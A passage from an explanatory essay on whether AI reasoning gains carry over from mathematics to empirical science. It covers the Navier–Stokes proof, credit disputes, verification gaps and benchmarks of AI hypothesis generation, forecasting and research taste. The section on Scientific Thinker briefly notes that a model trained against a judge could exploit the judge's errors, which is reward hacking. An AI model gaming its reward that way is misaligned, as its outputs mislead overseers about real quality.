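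Two restrictions make this hard. First, each pulse must also satisfy the equation, at least approximately, so it cannot simply be switched on where it is needed. In the proof, each pulse is chosen so that differences in speed within the swirl first amplify it and viscosity then damps it. Second, because a square is never negative, pulses can cancel stresses only within a limited range of directions, which Lei and Ren call a cone. The swirl must therefore have a shape that keeps the stress inside that range.

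The first set of pulses still leaves errors, and some of these point outside the cone. The proof deals with them by slightly changing the pulses. If the amplitude goes from 4 to 4 + v, the average of the square becomes

(4 + v)²/2 = 8 + 4v + v²/2.

The term 4v can be positive or negative, so a small adjustment can correct an error in either direction. With v = −0.1, this adjustment removes 0.4 and leaves a new error of 0.005. The proof repeats such corrections indefinitely, so that the remainder near the blowup vanishes faster than any power of λ. The remainder is then smooth enough to serve as the force f.

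### New ideas or known techniques

The argument combines mostly familiar ideas in a new and difficult way. Lei and Ren trace the short waves to earlier work on the stability of fluids. Using rapid oscillations to produce a required average stress is central to convex integration, a method that mathematicians had already applied to the same equations. They could design the oscillations fairly freely in those earlier constructions, whereas in OpenAI's proof the swirl determines which pulses can exist and how long they last. The proof works by exploiting this restriction.

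People were also close to the result. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) reports that two of its authors had already completed an unreleased proof for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. That proof amplified waves in the same way as OpenAI's later paper on those equations, and used the same reduced equations for the waves' size.

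Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the system. The dispute matters because an agent that independently finds a promising approach has shown more ability than one that completes someone else's, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which happened. In August, when OpenAI released ten results by an unreleased version of Astra, some specialists also suspected that key ideas had come from their unpublished work.

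In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed the October manuscripts and found the same mixture on a larger scale. The survey covered 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent. An AI system read each argument, picked out up to three devices that seemed important and searched for earlier versions of them. One common pattern was applying an established method in a new setting. For instance, one manuscript uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to study a well-known infinite group, and another uses a 2009 theorem about simple computer circuits to study patterns in whole numbers.

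Xie also judged some devices to be new, such as a way to bound the computation needed to multiply large matrices without giving an algorithm. But the survey found no new theory comparable to the major frameworks of modern mathematics, and in some cases the model had rediscovered known ideas without citing them. These judgements are provisional, since an AI made the first assessments, some of the literature searches were incomplete and Xie didn't verify the proofs. Still, Xie reports having already used one of the lemmas to extend a result about three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers, although the full proof is to appear in a separate paper.

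The unit distance result is more likely to count as original. It uses algebraic number theory to answer a question about points in a plane, and according to Liu, many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal.

It is too early to judge the Riemann proof in this way. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, and that he is not yet an expert in those parts. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure the proof was correct, but had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

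Ruthenis's claim that models can solve only problems very close to ones in their training data is now hard to defend for mathematics, unless "close" includes combining methods from distant fields. Forecasters also underestimated these models again. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. But every success so far has been in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. Understanding AI also notes that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

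### Why most science has no equivalent of Lean

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, argues that most science, unlike mathematics, can't be fully stated and checked. The Riemann hypothesis is a complete question because, once its terms are defined, nothing about the world can change the answer. But whether a drug slows the growth of tumours may depend on the dose, the type of tumour, the patient's other medicines and how doctors measure growth. Researchers often don't discover that one of these matters until the claim has failed somewhere, so they couldn't have stated it completely at the start.

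Checking is just as incomplete, and fields such as medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

A perfect check makes an unreliable model much more useful. OpenAI's agents wrote nearly 800 million tokens for each page of the Navier–Stokes paper. Much of that must have been failed attempts, checking and code, but the failures didn't matter to readers once the final proof passed the check.

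To see what happens without such a check, suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten are right. In mathematics, a proof checker would accept the ten correct proofs and reject the rest. In biology, a laboratory has to test the hypotheses with experiments. Suppose each experiment supports a correct hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The laboratory then retests the hypotheses that pass, with independent errors each time.

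| Stage | Correct hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one experiment each | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| After two | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Three rounds produce a reliable list, but the laboratory has to run about 1,070 experiments and discards half of the correct hypotheses. At ten experiments a year, this would take more than a century. The model reasons equally well in both fields in this example, so the difference comes entirely from the speed and accuracy of the checks.

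Better reasoning would help much more with laboratory experiments than with proofs that a checker can verify. If 20% of the model's hypotheses were right instead of 1%, 80% of those that passed a single experiment would be correct. A scientist who can rule out most bad explanations before testing them needs few experiments, and many sciences rely on this.

Some parts of science have good checks. A program can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one or test whether a formula agrees with a simulation. Models could make rapid progress on such problems without becoming better at the rest of science.

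### What models have done outside mathematics

Schwartz's own work with AI covers 36 manuscripts in 18 fields and was often correct but unremarkable. The number of fields supports the claim that current systems are broad, since few people could produce sound work in even a handful of them. But a correct paper can answer a question hardly anyone was asking, or draw a conclusion specialists already expected. In mathematics, a model can make an important contribution by solving a problem already recognised as important. Many sciences have fewer such problems, so researchers have to find a question that is both answerable and worth answering.

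Agents score lower on benchmarks that measure correctness. ReplicationBench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published astrophysics papers, and in early 2026 the best models scored below 20%. In PaperArena, agents use tools to find and combine information from scientific papers to answer questions. The best agent scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs.

Both sets of figures predate GPT-6 Astra. Given how quickly models improved on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026, the figures probably don't describe current models, but they are a useful baseline. If models improve as quickly on these benchmarks as they have in mathematics, the case for general gains will be stronger, provided developers haven't trained the models on similar tasks.

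An apparent discovery in biology shows how hard it can be to say what a model contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. But a research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

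Both accounts could be true. Claude may have noticed something the group had missed, or organised existing findings into a clearer explanation, and either would be useful. But if the group had already reached the main conclusion, the case would provide little evidence of general scientific reasoning. Finding out would require comparing what the group knew before it consulted Claude with what Claude added, then checking whether later experiments confirmed the additions.

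The Navier–Stokes dispute raises the same question about credit, but Lean can at least settle whether the theorem is true. A biologist who doubts the enzyme claim has to examine the experiments as well as the history.

### Three reasons for the gap

Models may have achieved less in the empirical sciences than in mathematics because they lack data and experiments, because they lack a way to check their answers, or because they reason less well about science. Only the last explanation would support the view that the gains in reasoning are narrow.

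Suppose that a group of chemists asks a model why their new battery loses capacity after 200 charges. One explanation is that the electrodes crack. Another is that they react with the electrolyte, the liquid between them. The model might fail to find the cause in any of these situations:

- Nobody has opened a used battery, and the existing measurements fit both explanations. The missing data would defeat a human expert too.
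- The model proposes the right explanation among several others, but the chemists have no affordable way to find out which is correct. Here the model has reasoned well and the check is missing.
- The records include a batch with a different electrolyte that lost capacity just as fast. This counts against the second explanation, but the model recommends it anyway. This is a failure of reasoning.

The first two can also hide a failure of reasoning. A good chemist who lacked data would ask for a used battery to be opened, or suggest a cheap experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. A model that instead confidently picks one explanation is reasoning badly as well as lacking data.

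Missing checks can also weaken reasoning during training, because RLVR gives models far less practice at interpreting experiments than at writing proofs. If this has left models worse at interpreting experiments, then their practice in mathematics has failed to carry over, as the narrow view predicts. Weak results in the empirical sciences are therefore evidence against carry-over if they come from missing checks in training, but not if they come from missing checks when the model is used.

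The best way to isolate reasoning is to compare models with people who have the same information. PaperArena comes close to this. The papers already exist, so nobody has to run an experiment, and graders can check each response against a known answer. Missing data and missing checks therefore can't easily explain why the best agent scored less than half as much as the experts. ReplicationBench also supplies a known result to aim for. But both benchmarks require agents to use tools over many steps, so poor tool use, lost details or a weak harness could explain some of the failures. These would be real weaknesses, but they aren't specific to scientific reasoning.

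If Schwartz's manuscripts were often correct, faulty reasoning can't have been their main problem. They may have been unremarkable because the model had no new data or chose dull questions.

The enzyme claim can't separate the three causes until someone establishes how much of the discovery was Claude's.

The stronger evidence of weak reasoning comes from AI research, where Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew conclusions their results didn't support. A lack of data explains little of that failure, because the agents could have run more experiments.

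## Scientific intuition

Before any results come in, a scientist with good intuition can propose an idea worth testing, predict which results will hold, and choose the experiment worth funding. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model could be good at one and poor at another. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, agents began with reasonable ideas but chose badly once those ideas failed.

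### Ideas for other people's puzzles

The largest test of how well models propose ideas used questions that scientists had already worked on. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses based on their own papers.

For each preprint, an OpenAI model separated the authors' hypotheses from the puzzle they were meant to explain. In one example, the puzzle is why people who borrow as a group, each liable for the others' debts, repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that members watch and put pressure on one another. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models only the puzzle and some background, and asked for hypotheses. They then invited each author to rate five of these from 1 to 9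 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. About 6% of the invited scientists, 6,749 people, took part and returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Models without reasoning training tended to give similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Reasoning models gave more varied ones, and Bao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the diversity of these models' hypotheses from that of the human authors' hypotheses. This mildly supports the view that the gains are general, because the reasoning models had practised mostly on problems with checkable answers, not on biology puzzles. But more varied hypotheses aren't necessarily better, and the study compared different models rather than the same model before and after reasoning training.

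The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that an expected effect is absent. In the loan example, one might be that pressure from other members makes no difference to repayment. Every model, as well as an agent that could search the web, proposed these far less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Journals publish few negative results, and what didn't work is mostly recorded in notebooks or discussed in the laboratory. If they are right, more training on mathematics won't fix the problem.

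The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models. Scientists usually write a preprint after seeing their results, so authors who found no effect could say they had predicted none. A model given only a question beginning with "why" has less evidence that there may be nothing to explain. The reasoning models also dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so their ratings aren't a neutral measure of quality. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Among ideas that a scientist rated equally novel, feasible and probable, an increase of 0.1 in resemblance raised willingness to pursue the idea by about 0.13 points. A full point of novelty raised it by 0.12, and a full point of probability by 0.31. A model could therefore score well by predicting what the scientist already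 believed. The most-cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the models' ideas, however they rated them.

Other studies compare models' ideas with people's more directly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers rated AI ideas about 0.6 points more novel than those of language-processing researchers, with no clear difference in feasibility. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six newer models with what research communities later published. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the communities but seldom the same concrete approaches, and their match with human ideas was only 18% of the human level.

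In *IdeaTaste*'s blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that failing to match human papers is not a reliable sign of originality. The proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

Even a modest share of good ideas can be useful to someone who can recognise them. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated about a quarter of GPT-4's suggestions 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. If each idea independently had a 25% chance of scoring that high, a scientist who read ten would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one. This resembles pass@10 in mathematics, except that the scientist has to check the ideas.

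### Forecasting experiments

In BrainBench, a 2024 test, language models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were right more often than the experts. In 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can also predict the results of social science experiments. These findings suggest that models absorb patterns from more papers than any person could read. But choosing between two finished abstracts, as in BrainBench, is easier than predicting a result from a study's plan.

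A forecast is also useless as a test if the model has already read the result. Researchers usually guard against this by testing only results published after the model's training data ended, but a model with web access may still find the paper. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asks models to predict the scores that AI experiments will report. It adds a stricter test, collecting forecasts as soon as new papers appeared, before outside search services had indexed them, and discarding any for which the model had retrieved the paper.

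Under these conditions, GPT-5 with web search forecast 79 results from 52 papers. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the real scores, so it clearly had some skill, but its average error was 14.1 points. A model can achieve a high correlation by predicting which kinds of task are hard, which is little help to a researcher choosing between two methods whose scores will probably differ by three points.

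*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) checks the forecasts themselves for leakage. A checker lists every system the model names and searches for its release date. A forecast fails if it names a system that was released after the training data ended and that the model couldn't have invented independently. A correct number doesn't fail a forecast, since otherwise good forecasts would count as cheating, but this means the check misses numbers the model remembered without naming their source. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, directly challenges the idea that reasoning gains carry over.

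Experts can often tell which results they can predict, but models seem unable to. *SciPredict* (2026) tested forecasts of experiments in the natural sciences. Some leading models were more accurate overall than the human experts, but the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their confidence. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

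Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 experiments. An expert calls ten of the results predictable and gets eight of them right, then gets nine of the other 90 right, for a total of 17. A model gets 20 right, but its confidence doesn't indicate which ones. If the laboratory skipped the expert's ten experiments and relied on the predictions instead, it would be wrong about two results, compared with about eight if it did the same with the model's ten most confident predictions.

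If the gains are general, the Olympiad model's tendency to admit failure should extend to other subjects. *SciPredict*'s results (April 2026) suggest that it had not yet extended to predicting the results of experiments.

### Choosing what to pursue

Research taste also requires rejecting weak ideas, and models tend to accept too many of them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave 12 leading models machine learning proposals whose soundness human reviewers had assessed. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 74% of the weak proposals on average. A harsher prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but the models then passed only 36.1% of the sound ones.

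In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers and rank them. A separate agent then tried to run them all. Model auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking the first experiment on the list. The result is tentative because the sample was only seven papers and the auditors were models, but it suggests that models can propose worthwhile experiments without being much good at picking the best.

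Bao and colleagues tried to teach this kind of judgement. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the scientist prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index. Scores of 1.5 and 1.0 give a probability of 62%. Training raises the score of the preferred hypothesis relative to the other, and widens the gap more when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The model learns separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. These are ingredients of a choice, but the model isn't trained to predict which hypothesis the scientist would pursue.

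The trained model outperformed leading models by up to 27%, but its accuracy was still modest. In a comparison by field, it agreed with the scientists on 57 to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Existing reward models scored 47 to 55%. When Bao and colleagues asked o4-mini's research agent directly which of two ideas was better, it reached 59 to 61%, not far behind the trained model. But models asked this way changed their answers when only the wording changed.

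Bao and colleagues also report that their model exceeded 61%, the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other. That figure comes from reviews of whole papers, mostly at computer science conferences, so it is only a rough guide to how often two biologists would agree about a hypothesis.

Even so, a small model learned something about scientists' judgement from at most about 20,000 comparisons. Reasoning models that do well at contest mathematics had not learned as much of it from their training. This fits the view that developers can broaden a model's abilities by training it on one task at a time. It is also some evidence against broad transfer, but not much, because none of these studies compares the same model's judgement before and after reasoning training.

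*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations instead of ratings to train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which papers would have more impact. It did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers then used the judge's verdicts as rewards to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. This method works without an answer key, but the second model could learn to exploit the judge's errors, a form of reward hacking. Citations also measure attention, which a paper can get for being useful, fashionable or wrong.

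### Human taste is trained too

Supporters of the general view can object that scientists also have to learn taste. A chemist acquires it over years of reading, failed experiments and criticism from colleagues, and it may be of little use in ecology. If human taste is trained and specific to a field, needing to train a model in each field doesn't show that the model lacks general ability.

Bao and colleagues trained one version of their model on ratings from all fields and others on ratings from a single field, which allows a partial test. For each field, the table shows the percentage of the time that the all-fields version, and then the single-field version, agreed with scientists in that field.

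| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63, 69 | 57, 62 | 64, 67 |
| Chemistry | 63, 60 | 59, 48 | 68, 62 |
| Medicine | 62, 67 | 66, 60 | 68, 66 |
| Social science | 63, 64 | 62, 62 | 64, 67 |

In biology, which supplied most of the preprints, the specialised version did better on every measure, so some scientific taste seems to be specific to a field. In chemistry, which supplied only 3%, the all-fields version did better on every measure, apparently because it had learned something from other fields' ratings that also applied to chemistry. Scientific Judge is stronger evidence that some taste is shared across fields, because it also worked in fields missing from its training data.

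Human taste also changes over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated AI-generated ideas in two waves, with the same control idea included repeatedly, and their judgement drifted. A model that disagrees with a person's ratings on one day may be closer to that person's ratings on another.

The objection is therefore partly right. Models and people both need training in taste, and taste learned in one field can carry over to another. But chemists develop taste while learning to do research, whereas the reasoning models still judged ideas poorly after becoming very good at set problems. A fair comparison would require knowing how well chemists rate ecologists' hypotheses.

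Training on ratings or citations also teaches a model what researchers in a field currently like. A model trained on geologists' opinions from 1930 would probably have learned to reject continental drift. Bao and colleagues distinguish copying current taste, which their model can do to some extent, from taking part in the arguments that change a field's standards.

### Who chooses in practice

Most scientists who use ChatGPT to develop ideas still supply the question or the idea themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found this by analysing messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free research plan. OpenAI employs Shan and Chatterji and pays Liao as a contractor, and it benefits if scientists appear to find its product useful.

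About 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages about research ideas. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, they asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36% of such messages, asked a specific question in 35% and asked it to propose something in 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals when exploring broad directions. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to improve or evaluate it.

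This division of labour fits the evidence on what models do well, but scientists may not have chosen it for that reason. They may prefer their own ideas, as Bao and colleagues' participants did. The participants had also signed up for an AI plan, and nobody could read the messages to check how software had classified them.

Scientists also use AI to help judge research. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, cites *Nature*'s report that more than a quarter of them used it to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. If models are as lenient with manuscripts as they were with *SoundnessBench*'s proposals, they could overrate weak papers.

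The research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that using AI for ideas will concentrate research on the same popular topics. This is plausible for models without reasoning training, which tended to converge in Bao and colleagues' results, but less so for reasoning models. The messages don't show whether this is happening, because they record what scientists asked, not what they went on to study. Liao says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, or how much influence those ideas have.
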